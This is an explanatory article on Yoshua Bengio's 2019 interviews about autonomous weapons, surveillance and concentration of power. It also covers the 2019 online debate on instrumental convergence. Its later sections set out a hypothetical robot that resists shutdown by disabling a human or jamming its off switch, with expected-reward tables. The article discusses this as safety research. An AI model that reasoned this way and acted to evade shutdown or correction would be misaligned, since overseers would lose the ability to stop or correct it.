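# Yoshua Bengio's 2019 Turing Award interviews on autonomous weapons, surveillance and concentration of power

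## What was the award, and which interviews did Bengio give around it?

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist, a professor at the University of Montreal and one of the founders of deep learning, the method behind most of today's artificial intelligence. On 27 March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) named him, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun winners of the 2018 Turing Award, its yearly prize. In many of the interviews he gave around that date, Bengio talked about the dangers of his field as well as its successes. He warned of weapons that choose their own targets, of surveillance and of power being concentrated in few hands, but he dismissed the idea of machines turning on their makers. In 2023 he began to warn that humanity could lose control of AI, so the 2019 interviews show what he feared before then, and it matters which of them give his own words.

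ACM has given the Turing Award since 1966. It is named after Alan Turing, the British mathematician who set out the foundations and limits of computing, and newspapers often call it the Nobel Prize of computing. ACM quadrupled the prize to $1 million in November 2014, with Google paying all of it, according to Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun split the $1 million and received the award at a banquet in San Francisco on 15 June 2019.

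ACM's (2019) announcement, *Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution Receive ACM A.M. Turing Award*, contrasted the winners' method with ordinary programming, in which a programmer writes out each step the computer is to take. In deep learning, a learning algorithm instead extracts from a mass of data the patterns that connect an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, with the desired output, such as the label "cat". A neural network stores these patterns. It consists of layers of simple simulated units, and "deep" refers to the number of layers. Each unit influences others through connections of different strengths, or "weights", and training changes the weights until the network gives the right answers. The standard training method, backpropagation, measures the error at the output and passes it back through the network towards the input to find how the weights should change to reduce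 it.

In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation lets a network form its own internal representations of data. In 2012 Hinton and two students almost halved the error rate in ImageNet, a well-known contest in recognising objects in pictures. LeCun developed convolutional networks, which most image recognition came to use. Bengio worked more on language. In the 1990s he combined neural networks with probabilistic models of sequences, which contributed to a system for reading handwritten cheques. His 2000 paper introduced a way to represent the meaning of words as long lists of numbers, and his group later introduced a form of "attention" that led to breakthroughs in machine translation. He also developed generative adversarial networks, which produce original images, with Ian Goodfellow.

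The same techniques have both peaceful and military uses. In a joint Q&A with the other two winners in Communications of the ACM, LeCun recalled that when he joined Facebook, he was surprised to find a small group using convolutional networks to recognise faces. He had expected the networks to be used for tasks like telling dogs from cars. By 2019 their use for face recognition was standard, so a reporter's question to a laureate about face recognition concerned the laureates' own work.

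Hinton was by then a vice-president at Google and LeCun the chief AI scientist at Facebook. Bengio had stayed at the University of Montreal, where he was also scientific director of Mila, the AI research institute he founded. The press emphasised this. The New York Times' *He Helped Create A.I. Now, He Worries About ‘Killer Robots.’* (2019), a profile by Dan Bilefsky dated 29 March, said he had "studiously avoided Silicon Valley". He was freer than his fellow winners to criticise the large technology companies, but he did have ties to the industry. He had co-founded Element AI, a Montreal software company, and Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth* listed him as an adviser to Microsoft.

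### Why reporters asked him about dangers

Bengio had publicly opposed autonomous weapons for years before the award. On 28 July 2015, researchers published an open letter in Buenos Aires that asked for a ban on weapons able to select and attack targets without human intervention. More than 3,000 AI researchers, scientists and other professionals had signed by then (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2015), and Bengio also signed it. In August 2017 he signed another letter as a founder of Element AI, along with the founders of more than a hundred other companies. UNSW's *Killer robots* (2017), a press release from the Australian university where one of the organisers worked, includes his reasons. He wrote that such weapons offended his sense of ethics, would probably lead to a very dangerous escalation, and would hurt the good uses of AI. He also wrote that they were a matter for the international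 community, as biological, chemical and nuclear weapons had been.

His views on broader AI safety were newer. In January 2017 he attended a conference at Asilomar in California, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and signed the AI principles it produced. Afterwards, in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, Conn (2017) suggested to him that he had not been thinking about AI safety quite as much before the conference. "True," he answered, adding that he had not really known the people who worked on it.

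That interview already contains most of the themes of 2019. In Conn's paraphrase, Bengio divided safety into two problems. The first was an AI "not doing what we meant", which most speakers at Asilomar had discussed, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The second was people misusing AI for unethical ends, which he thought the conference had neglected. He told Conn he was really concerned that AI would worsen the concentration of wealth and power seen over the previous thirty years. He also accepted the principle of value alignment, that the goals of highly autonomous systems should match human values, and objected only to the word "assured", because a perfect match might not be possible. So by 2019 he already knew the argument about machines with the wrong goals. He had heard it from Russell, one of its best-known advocates, and found the proposals inspiring, but he left the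 conference more worried about misuse.

In November 2018, months before the award, MIT Technology Review published an interview with Bengio, part of which is reproduced in Slashdot's *Yoshua Bengio, a Grand Master of Modern AI*. He said that AI research naturally tends to concentrate power, money and researchers, and that laws and treaties should help make killer robots morally unacceptable. A few weeks later, in *The Montréal Declaration: Why we must develop AI responsibly*, Bengio (2018) wrote that lethal autonomous weapons had concerned him "from the get-go". He also discussed job losses and discrimination in the essay, but not the possibility of a machine escaping its makers' control.

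Bengio wrote the essay to promote the Montreal Declaration, which he had helped to draft. It began as a draft at a university forum in November 2017. The organisers then held some 15 workshops with more than 500 citizens, experts and other interested people, and the final text was ready for signature on 4 December 2018. *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Dilhac, Abrassart, Bengio and colleagues, 2018) sets out ten principles, from well-being to sustainable development, each with a handful of rules. The rule that reporters picked up, under "Responsibility", is that the "decision to kill must always be made by human beings", and it also forbids passing responsibility for that decision to an AI system.

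Other rules in the Montreal Declaration relate to the rest of what he would say in 2019. One bars the use of AI to impose a way of life on people through oppressive surveillance. Another asks that AI help to end domination based on differences of power, wealth or knowledge, and a third is aimed at monopolies. The declaration contains very little about machines acting against human intentions. The closest rule is that people must always be able to verify that AI systems are doing what they were programmed for. The declaration was written by a committee, and Bengio was one of more than a dozen contributors under the philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac, so individual rules don't necessarily reflect his personal opinion. Still, his own essay gives these subjects similar relative emphasis.

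### Two meanings of "killer robot"

Much of the confusion about what Bengio feared in 2019 comes from the term "killer robot". In arms control, it usually means a weapon that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making or authorising the decision, as in the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018). People still build such a weapon, tell it what to look for and send it out, but nobody decides on each attack. Even without any desires of its own, it can kill the wrong people because it recognises them badly, because somebody has hacked it, or because its owner is a despot who wants them dead.

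In films, killer robots turn on the people who made them, out of anger or a wish to be free. Bengio called this the "Terminator scenario" and thought it ridiculous, but he also wanted a treaty against killer robots. These opinions are consistent, and Bilefsky reported them in neighbouring paragraphs. Russell had talked at Asilomar about a third possibility, distinct from both weapons and the film scenario, in which a system without emotions does harm because its goals differ from what people intended.

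Some of the award coverage mixed all of these concerns together. *Artificial intelligence pioneers awarded tech's 'Nobel Prize'*, an Associated Press story in The Christian Science Monitor, mentions fears that the researchers' work "might spiral out of control" and that humanity could end up living at the mercy of machines. It then says that all three winners share some of those concerns, and gives the example of AI weapons that wipe out humanity. The passage doesn't quote Bengio. The reporter probably asked about weapons and described the answer in the language of science fiction, so the passage alone doesn't show that Bengio was already warning about losing control of AI.

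### The interviews of 2019

This section covers eight interviews from that year, which vary a good deal in how much of what Bengio said they include. The earliest is a question-and-answer interview with the journal Nature, held in January and published on 4 April. His remarks to Nature are taken here from Common Dreams' *Pioneer in Field Warns Dangers Posed by Artificial Intelligence 'Very Real'*, a news report published the same day. The Nature interview was not strictly an award interview, because Bengio did not yet know he had won. He later told Synced's *Yoshua Bengio on the Turing Award* (2019) that ACM had telephoned him about three weeks before the public announcement, which means early March.

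Four pieces come from the week of the award. Hinton and Bengio spoke together to Bloomberg News for *Canadian artificial intelligence 'godfathers' win Turing Award* (2019). Jonathan Vanian talked to Bengio the day before the announcement for a Fortune newsletter, *Celebrating the Godfathers of Deep Learning* (2019). iNFOnews carried a story by the Canadian Press, a news agency, about weapons, and Bilefsky's profile followed. Three more pieces came in June: the joint piece in the ACM magazine, a conversation with the technology news site Synced at a conference in California, and a long interview in Montreal. The last, Takahashi's *Interview with Yoshua Bengio, Pioneer of AI* (2019), is the only full transcript.

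| Date of interview (2019) | Where | Form | Weapons | Surveillance | Concentration of power | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January; published 4 April | Nature, via Common Dreams | Q&A, known through a reporter's selection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Before the announcement; published 27 March | Bloomberg News, with Hinton | Reporter's selection | Yes, in paraphrase | Not printed | Not printed | Not printed |
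| 26 March; published 2 April | Fortune | Reporter's selection | Not printed | Not printed | Not printed | Not printed |
| Week of the award | Canadian Press, in iNFOnews | Reporter's selection | Yes | Yes, as a way to find targets | Not printed | Not printed |
| Published 29 March | The New York Times | Reporter's selection | Yes | Not printed | Not printed | Yes, and dismissed |
| Published June | Communications of the ACM, with Hinton and LeCun | Published Q&A | Not printed | Not printed | Yes | Not printed |
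| 7 June; published 17 June | Takahashi | Full transcript | Yes | Not raised | Yes | Not raised |
| Mid-June; published 17 June | Synced | Published Q&A | Yes | Not printed | Not printed | Not printed |

If an article doesn't mention a danger, that is only weak evidence that Bengio didn't raise it. A reporter with a thousand words keeps what suits the story, and Vanian's newsletter story was about how hard it had once been to get funding for neural networks. We can infer almost nothing about Bengio from the absence of dangers in it. Weapons come up in six of the eight interviews, which may partly reflect what he most wanted to talk about and partly what makes a headline. The published Q&As in Synced and the ACM magazine are better evidence because they include the questions, but magazines cut and edit Q&As too.

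When the laureates appear together, paraphrase can also obscure who said what. Bloomberg News, for example, attributes its sentence about weapons to Hinton and Bengio jointly. In *Neural Net Worth*, Hinton worries about autonomous weapons, and LeCun warns that governments could track people and try to control their behaviour. Bengio says that society's collective wisdom is not keeping up with the technology. A careless summary of "what the Turing winners fear" would credit Bengio with both of the other men's warnings.

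The conversation of 7 June is therefore the best evidence of what he left out. Takahashi, a researcher who studies how societies live with AI, began by asking about human-level AI, so the subject had already come up. Later she asked an open question about which of the many risks concerned him most. He named a threat to democracy and the stability of society, and said its causes were killer drones, political advertising on social networks, concentration of power and the unrest that rapid automation might bring. He did not mention machines that people could no longer control.

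## What did he warn about in 2019, and how good were the arguments?

Bengio put killer drones first in the list of risks he gave Takahashi, and he argued about weapons in more detail than about anything else. In the week of the award he told the Canadian Press, whose story ran in iNFOnews, that face recognition and other computer vision could soon pick out people or places for drone strikes. "You could basically select a particular list of people and have them killed," he said.

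Someone would draw up the list and supply photographs. A network trained on faces would turn each photograph, and each face the drone's camera sees, into a string of numbers, and the drone would attack when a face's string was close enough to a photograph's. A person would choose the names, but the software would match them to people in the street, and it could be wrong. Little of this was speculative in 2019. Under Project Maven, the US military was already using machine learning to scan drone video for targets in the Middle East and Africa, and it eventually wanted to load the software onto the drones themselves. Google had let its Maven contract lapse the year before, after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter.

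Hinton told the same reporter that such weapons were "coming now", and compared them with landmines: "They're very stupid, but they're lethal and they're autonomous." He was right that autonomy doesn't require intelligence, since a mine kills whoever steps on it without anyone deciding on that death. The comparison is less helpful as an argument for a ban, because people came to hate mines for being unable to tell a soldier from a child. Bengio's drone is frightening because it can tell people apart, and a government could defend it as more humane than a bomb. Graham Taylor, who headed an AI ethics centre at the University of Guelph, expected armed forces to make a similar argument, that the technology would reduce civilian casualties. He replied that these systems make mistakes, and that it is then hard to hold any individual responsible.

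### A treaty without the great powers

Bengio wanted an international ban on autonomous weapons, and he argued that it could help even if the countries with the best weapons refused to sign, which was the usual objection. The United States, China and Russia never joined the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines. Yet American companies gradually stopped making mines, he said, "because of the moral stigma that became attached to doing this". He thought treaties also set social norms that influence countries that don't join.

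He had said something similar to MIT Technology Review in November 2018. Some people object that a rogue country will build killer robots anyway. He proposed making that country feel guilty and building defences. He saw a big difference between weapons that destroy drones and weapons that target humans, and he accepted AI in defensive weapons and non-lethal military work. He admitted that nobody would ever prevent killer robots completely.

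The history of landmines partly supports him. According to Amnesty International USA, writing about the American policy of 2020, the United States had not used anti-personnel mines since 1991, apart from a single munition in 2002. It had not exported them since 1992 or produced them since 1997, and 41 of the more than 50 countries that once made mines had stopped. The United States therefore followed much of the treaty despite refusing to sign it. But it stopped using and exporting mines before the treaty existed, so the treaty can't have caused those changes, though the campaign that led to it may have. The end of production is ambiguous too, because mine makers sell to governments and stop producing when the Pentagon stops ordering, whether or not their directors feel ashamed. Bengio may have been right about the companies' motives, but these dates aren't evidence of it.

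Events since 2019 support the argument less well. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* counts seven American landmine policies since 1996. In January 2020, ten months after Bengio spoke, the first Trump administration allowed production and use again. President Biden tightened the rules in 2022, but in late 2024 his administration announced that it would give Ukraine mines of the banned type, as Abramson (2026) recounts in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

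The US Department of War (2025) then lifted the Biden limits in a memo of 2 December. Its interim rules let commanders use mines anywhere in the world in major contingencies, and let the department produce new ones, as long as every mine destroys itself within 30 days and has a back-up that disables it. The department gives as its legal obligation a 1996 protocol that the United States had accepted, part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and never mentions the Ottawa Treaty. A weak rule was still constraining a great power that had agreed to it, which counts against the view that a strong treaty can work without the great powers.

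Five members have also left the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five had accepted both the ban and the stigma against mines, but they withdrew once a war came close, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow. According to Abramson, Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. Finland plans to acquire one million (Overton, 2026, *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*).

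The human toll of the withdrawals is not yet visible. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, but ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the increase to Myanmar and Syria.

Landmines therefore support a narrower claim than Bengio's. A treaty can help make a weapon so shameful that even countries that haven't joined mostly avoid it, at least while they have little need of it. Such a treaty is still very valuable. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) counts 162 remaining members, and 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. But autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatize. Mines were an old weapon that the United States could mostly do without, whereas the leading military powers are developing autonomous weapons now, during a war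 in Europe, when states want them most.

### The UN talks

Bengio's complaint about the United Nations has held up much better. An expert group under the CCW had been discussing autonomous weapons since November 2017, and he told the Canadian Press that a few opponents were enough to slow it down considerably. In June he told Takahashi that UN committees often decide by complete consensus, so "if just one country in the committee says no, there's no treaty".

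That is roughly what happened more than seven years later. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty. The CCW's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

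*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the negotiations in detail. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is not neutral, but his details fit the outcome. Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening delegates had put square brackets, which mark disputed text, around all the important parts. On Friday night the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and both were gone by half past three. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

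Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in some conflicts, but not on a wide scale. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, reports that more than 100 countries pressed for a binding agreement and pointed to AI-powered weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. AI-powered weapons are a broader category, because AI can help find a target while a person still decides whether to attack. None of these accounts describes a drone working through a list of faces. Hinton and Bengio were right about where the technology was going, but by the activists' account fully autonomous weapons were still rare in late 2026.

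Bengio's landmine example also suggests a way around the consensus problem, although he didn't mention it in the Canadian Press story. Talks on mines stalled in the CCW in the 1990s for the same reason. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, went outside the CCW and invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a ban, and 122 countries did. Løvold thinks supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons must now look outside the CCW too. Russia and the United States couldn't veto such a treaty, but they probably wouldn't join it either. It would then have to influence them through stigma alone, which is the part of Bengio's case that has held up worst.

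### Surveillance

The face recognition in Bengio's imagined weapon would be just as useful for government surveillance. In the Nature interview, he warned that authoritarian governments could abuse both surveillance and killer drones. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, he said the most worrying work was "not happening in broad daylight" but in military laboratories, security organisations and private companies that served governments or the police. He also warned that AI could worsen racial and gender discrimination.

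He was blunter about China. In February 2019, in London for a talk at Amnesty International UK's offices, he told Bloomberg that he was concerned about the use of his technology to control people's behaviour and influence their minds. "This is the 1984 Big Brother scenario," he said, in the excerpt in Slashdot's *Deep Learning 'Godfather' Yoshua Bengio Worries About China's Use of AI*. He found it "more and more scary". The excerpt doesn't explain what AI adds to ordinary surveillance, but it fairly clearly adds scale. A city can install far more cameras than its police can watch, and software that recognises faces removes that limit.

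He thought the problem extended beyond dictatorships. In the first week of April he joined more than two dozen other AI researchers in calling on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition, its face-recognition software, to police departments. They wrote that "legislation and safeguards to prevent misuse are not in place". This argument is modest and good. It doesn't assume that the police have bad intentions, and it requires no forecast, because Amazon was already selling the product. Its limitation is that a police department refused by Amazon can buy from another company, which is a reason to want a law. Bengio did want one, and had told Bloomberg that the use of people's faces to track them "should be highly regulated".

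Oddly, surveillance is missing from the list of biggest risks he gave Takahashi in June, even though she had brought up China and its huge stock of data. He replied that many people found it difficult to trust China's political system to behave responsibly, but he also criticised the United States over climate change and said that people should not set countries against each other. The omission probably doesn't mean that he had stopped worrying about surveillance two months after the Amazon letter. He was answering off the cuff, and surveillance fits under the heading he chose, a threat to democracy.

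### Power and democracy

"I think the biggest risk really is a threat to democracy," he told Takahashi, and blamed killer drones, political advertising, concentration of power and unrest from rapid automation. He did not explain how drones threaten democracy. The kill list suggests that a ruler who can kill opponents by machine depends less on soldiers who might refuse. Unlike the other threats, automation can do damage without anybody intending harm. Bengio told Bloomberg in February that AI might destroy jobs faster and on a larger scale than earlier technologies had.

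Faked video was another danger to politics, and he had helped invent the networks behind it. "People take for granted that if there's a picture, it's true," he told The McGill Tribune, the student newspaper at his old university, in *Yoshua Bengio on the future of AI*. He thought such fakes were still easy to detect, but expected an arms race between forgers and detection software.

He described two ways AI concentrates power. In the first, rulers can deliberately use AI "to keep that power, and to increase it", as he told Nature. Surveillance and targeted killing are obvious tools for this.

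Power can become concentrated in a few companies without anyone intending it. Bengio told MIT Technology Review that the best students want to go to the best companies, which have much more money and data than anybody else. Good researchers then make better products, which bring in more money and data, which attract more researchers. He added that "even in a democracy," it is dangerous to have too much power in a few hands.

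His June conversation with Synced contains some evidence for and against this. He said companies had "snapped up" a large proportion of the professors who taught machine learning, and very few senior people of his generation were still doing deep learning at universities. But he thought the situation was improving. Mila had grown from about five professors to twenty in six years, and some researchers now divided their time between a university and a company. Later, while answering a question about energy use, he mentioned that some models had become so big that only a few companies could run them, and Mila could not. He didn't connect this with the concentration of power, although it supports his case better than the loss of professors does, because a university can hire new professors but can't easily buy that much computing power.

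Bengio's argument is weakest where it moves from rich companies to a damaged democracy, because a company can dominate a market without controlling a government. In the list he gave Takahashi, only political advertising connects the two, and he did not say even roughly how many votes he thought it could change.

### Remedies

"Self-regulation is not going to work," Bengio told Nature. He wanted rules from governments or an international body. The New York Times also reported that he supported regulating AI in general. By June he sounded more trusting. When Takahashi mentioned Google, Apple and China, he said they probably wanted people to see them as responsible, and that he was optimistic about improving social norms through public discussion. This applies the landmine argument to companies. It is compatible with wanting laws, but it relies on concern for reputation, which did not stop five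 countries from leaving the Ottawa Treaty.

His most specific proposal was the data trust, a non-profit body or legal arrangement through which people own their data and allow only certain uses of it. A trust with enough data could negotiate better terms with the large technology companies. That would weaken the companies' advantage in data, but not the other two advantages he had described, their money and their researchers. He also said governments should consider new ways to redistribute wealth to address the losses from automation.

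Bengio thought national laws were not enough to deal with weapons or the misuse of AI in general. He told Synced that killer drones needed international treaties, and that tension between the United States and China was pushing things in the wrong direction. He went further with Takahashi, saying that countries had been too afraid of losing sovereignty to a higher level, for example an international government, "but we have to do that". Otherwise, he said, the world would not solve climate change or prevent the dangers of misused AI.

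The same states that would not accept the word "negotiate" in Geneva would have to agree to create a world authority able to overrule them, and Bengio did not say how to persuade them. Such an authority would also be a large concentration of power. He did want both scientists and ordinary citizens to have a say in where the limits lay, and he thought that in democratic countries the decisions should be democratic.

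Despite these warnings, he and Hinton told Bloomberg News that the benefits of deep learning would outweigh any ill effects, and that they expected it to improve business productivity vastly. He also hoped for progress in health care, education and the fight against climate change. "You can't blame the inventor of algebra for war," he told The New York Times, referring to the use of algebra to calculate the angles of missiles. The comparison is a little generous to his field, because it takes much less work to get from face recognition to a system for killing chosen people than from algebra to a missile. It's also hard to weigh a gain in productivity against a loss of democracy, especially if the people who gain the power also get most of the money.

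He was more careful with the McGill Tribune. He said AI could do something pretty good for society if people deployed it thoughtfully "rather than just driven by maximizing profits". By his own account, the money, the data and the best students were all going to companies.

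## What did he say in 2019 about machines escaping human control?

In the New York Times profile, Bengio explained why he called the Terminator scenario ridiculous. He said that machines have no egos and are not slaves who want freedom, and that people imagine a revolt because "we are projecting our psychology into the machines".

This is a convincing answer to the films. Anger and pride have a long evolutionary history in humans, and there is no obvious reason why training a network to label photographs would produce them. But the argument only covers harm that comes from human-like motives. A chess program has no ego, yet it takes its opponent's queen because that helps it win. A much more capable machine could similarly harm people because doing so helped it achieve a goal they had given it.

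Russell had raised this possibility at Asilomar, and in October 2019 he wrote about it in the same newspaper. In the article, which The Lowdown Blog (2019) quotes, he worried about a machine that could look further ahead than people and would pursue whatever objective they gave it.

### How far off was human-level AI?

Bengio also thought that machines as intelligent as people were a long way off, though he wouldn't say how long. In their joint interview with Bloomberg News, Hinton expected deep learning to reach human-like or even superhuman intelligence eventually. Bengio said that neural networks would first need new architectures, or ways of arranging their parts. In June he told Takahashi that machines lacked common sense, a grasp of cause and effect, and the ability to learn about the world by exploring it. He said they were not yet as intelligent as a two-year-old or a cat.

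Bengio was confident that people could build machines as intelligent as themselves, since the brain is a machine. When Takahashi mentioned a researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who expected such machines in 20 or 30 years, Bengio asked, "How does he know?" He said, "It could be ten years, it could be 100 years." He borrowed an image from LeCun, in which climbers near the top of a mountain see other mountains behind it but can't tell what higher peaks are still out of view.

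This was an honest answer, but it is hard to reconcile with treating the danger as remote. He couldn't rule out 2029, and ten years is not long to solve a research problem that might turn out to be very hard. His answer was easier to defend in an earlier interview with Martin Ford for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), where he refused to guess a date and said only that it would not happen in the next few years.

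### The Facebook debate

Bengio made his fullest statement that year about losing control of AI in a Facebook thread, not an interview. On 26 September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an opinion piece, *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, on Scientific American's blog network. LeCun posted it on Facebook, where he and Zador argued with Russell and others in the public comments, and Bengio joined in. Ben Pace copied the thread into *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). Bengio typed his comments himself, so they don't depend on what a reporter chose to quote, but he was writing in public to a friend and may have been more diplomatic than usual.

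The opinion piece is a longer version of Bengio's argument about projection. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never evolved, so LeCun and Zador concluded that intelligent machines would have no urge to survive or dominate. They added that even intelligent animals don't always seek dominance, citing female orangutans as an example. Their argument is weak because it assumes that only evolution can produce a drive to survive.

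One commenter, Elliot Olds, pointed out another way a machine could come to resist shutdown. If it were told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, it would try to stay on, because it can't make money while it is off. Staying on would be an instrumental goal, one pursued because it helps achieve another goal. Gaining power would be another, and both help with almost any final goal. Researchers call this "instrumental convergence" because machines with very different final goals would converge on the same few instrumental ones.

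### The coffee robot

Russell then gave an example simple enough to calculate, in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 10% chance that the human will switch the robot off before it gets back. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 0.9. If it presses the button first, it is certain to deliver the coffee, so its expected reward is 1. A robot that chooses whatever brings the most reward will press the button. Even a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown would be enough, because pressing the button doesn't reduce the reward in this example. Russell stressed that the robot would do this without hatred or a built-in survival instinct.

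Zador replied that a real robot is not all-powerful and that attacking people is risky for it, since they might retaliate. If the attack fails 20% of the time and people then destroy the robot, attacking is worth only 0.8, and the robot does better to leave the human alone. Russell answered, correctly, that changing the problem does not refute the solution to the original one, but Zador's point still matters for real robots. It is not very reassuring, though, because it makes people's safety depend on the robot being bad at fighting, and once its attacks fail less than 10% of the time, attacking is again the better choice.

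LeCun replied mainly that engineers would include safeguards in the objective. If harming a human carries a penalty of 10, pressing the button is worth 1 minus 10, or −9, and the robot will leave the human alone. Any penalty above 0.1 would be enough. LeCun compared a robot without such terms to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid as to build one.

The trouble is that the penalty applies only to what the designer thought of. Zador had suggested, as a harmless alternative to killing, that an all-powerful robot could put a forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is also something to avoid. Jamming the switch is a more modest version of the same idea:

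| The robot's choice | Expected reward if only coffee counts | Expected reward if harming a human costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the human alone | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Disable the human | 1 | −9 |
| Jam the off switch | 1 | 1 |

The designer can add a penalty for jamming the switch, but then the robot might lock the door or tell the human everything is fine. Another commenter, Richard Mallah, said there were too many such caveats to write them all into an objective, and that companies would be under pressure to sell AI before it was safe enough.

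Russell's best evidence came from Facebook, LeCun's own employer. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He meant this as an example of people correcting a bad objective, but Russell took it as proof that clever engineers do put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, since otherwise they would have had nothing to correct.

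Both men were right about Facebook, and by this point they agreed on more than their tone suggested. LeCun accepted that nobody can foresee all the consequences of an objective, and concluded that people must be able to change it. He thought they disagreed about the risk of building powerful systems whose bad objectives were "(somehow) un-modifiable". But the coffee example already suggests how an objective could become un-modifiable. If an engineer rewrites the robot's reward halfway to the kitchen, the coffee won't be fetched, just as if the engineer had switched the robot off, so the robot has the same reason to prevent either.

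LeCun also said that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. That is true, but a machine trading on the stock market never finishes its task. He thought that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to neutralise it would win. He also said that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance, and it then did its task without regard to the objective. That was a fair description of an image classifier in 2019, which doesn't plan. Russell thought it was beside the point, because he was worried about what would happen if the field kept to its usual method and the machines became much better at reaching their objectives.

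On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, Yann LeCun described HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as a case of value misalignment. He wanted to hardwire some limits into such machines, but thought the question too abstract until somebody had an idea of how to build one. So he didn't deny that a badly designed objective could make a machine dangerous, but he trusted engineers to prevent it and expected them to have time.

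The coffee argument is still going on. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) quotes Hinton saying that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects that a person you send for coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources. Her objection is strong against the claim that every intelligent agent would behave like Russell's robot, but weaker against Russell, because a person fetching coffee also cares about friends, the law and getting home for dinner. Coffee is the robot's only objective, and Russell complained that the field built machines with fixed objectives that left out most of those other things.

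### What Bengio thought

Bengio joined the thread by asking LeCun to respond to Russell's point. He later summarised both sides and said the disagreement came down to whether people could handle value misalignment. He wrote that it was "not clear we can for sure", but that it seemed reasonable to think they eventually could. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when the stakes were existential.

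That is a useful way to describe the disagreement, though probably too kind to everyone. Nobody in the thread had calculated 99.9%, and Russell did not think success was nearly certain. He said there was no hope of working out the right values in advance and putting them into the machine.

Bengio then asked how anyone could guarantee, even if engineers found ways to keep AI aligned, that no single person would unleash a dangerous system out of stupidity or, more likely, greed for power. He had talked about this danger all year and said it was very concerning even without superintelligent AI. He also applied the idea of misalignment to people and companies, whose interests can differ from the common good, and saw concentration of power and misaligned machines as partly the same problem. He thought that no person, company or AI should have too much power.

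He agreed with LeCun that people have far more control over a machine's objectives than over each other's. But he thought AI systems might one day surpass human intellectual power in ways that could "foil our attempts" to give them safe objectives. He wrote that this was probably not near but seemed hard to rule out completely. He wanted more research on value alignment and on how machines could learn moral values.

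LeCun answered that if people could build AI that powerful, they could build equally powerful AI to set its objectives. He compared this to the discriminator in Bengio's own generative adversarial networks, which judges whether a generator's images look real. Bengio replied that this works badly if the discriminator stays fixed, because the generator ends up producing the same kind of output over and over. The safety worry is that a machine might likewise learn to do only what a flawed judge of good behaviour happens to reward.

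He preferred Russell's own proposal, to make the machine uncertain about what people want. As Russell explained in Scientific American, such a machine would not have a strong incentive to disable its off switch. Suppose the robot estimates a 90% chance that its trip is worth 1 to the human and a 10% chance that it is about to do damage worth −5. Suppose also that it expects the human to switch it off only in the second case. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9, because the human prevents the damage. Jamming it is worth 0.9 minus 0.5, or 0.4. The robot therefore does better if the human can stop it. This depends on the human noticing the danger in time, and on the robot remaining uncertain. If it became sure, rightly or wrongly, that the trip was harmless, it would gain nothing by leaving the switch alone.

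In the last comment Pace copied, Bengio questioned LeCun's plan of correcting mistakes as they appear. When the agents were "just weak humans", he wrote, misalignment did limited and local damage. More powerful agents would find it easier to exploit gaps in the rules, and the damage could threaten all of society, with little time to react. He meant mainly large companies and governments, and only potentially AI systems, but his reasoning is very close to Russell's.

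### Turner's criticism

Alex Turner, who had spent that summer trying to prove that instrumental convergence exists, later reviewed the debate and thought it badly confused. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio and thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points, but he doubted that many people had changed their minds. His main complaint was that the debaters never asked how likely seeking power is to be a machine's best strategy, given its surroundings and possible goals.

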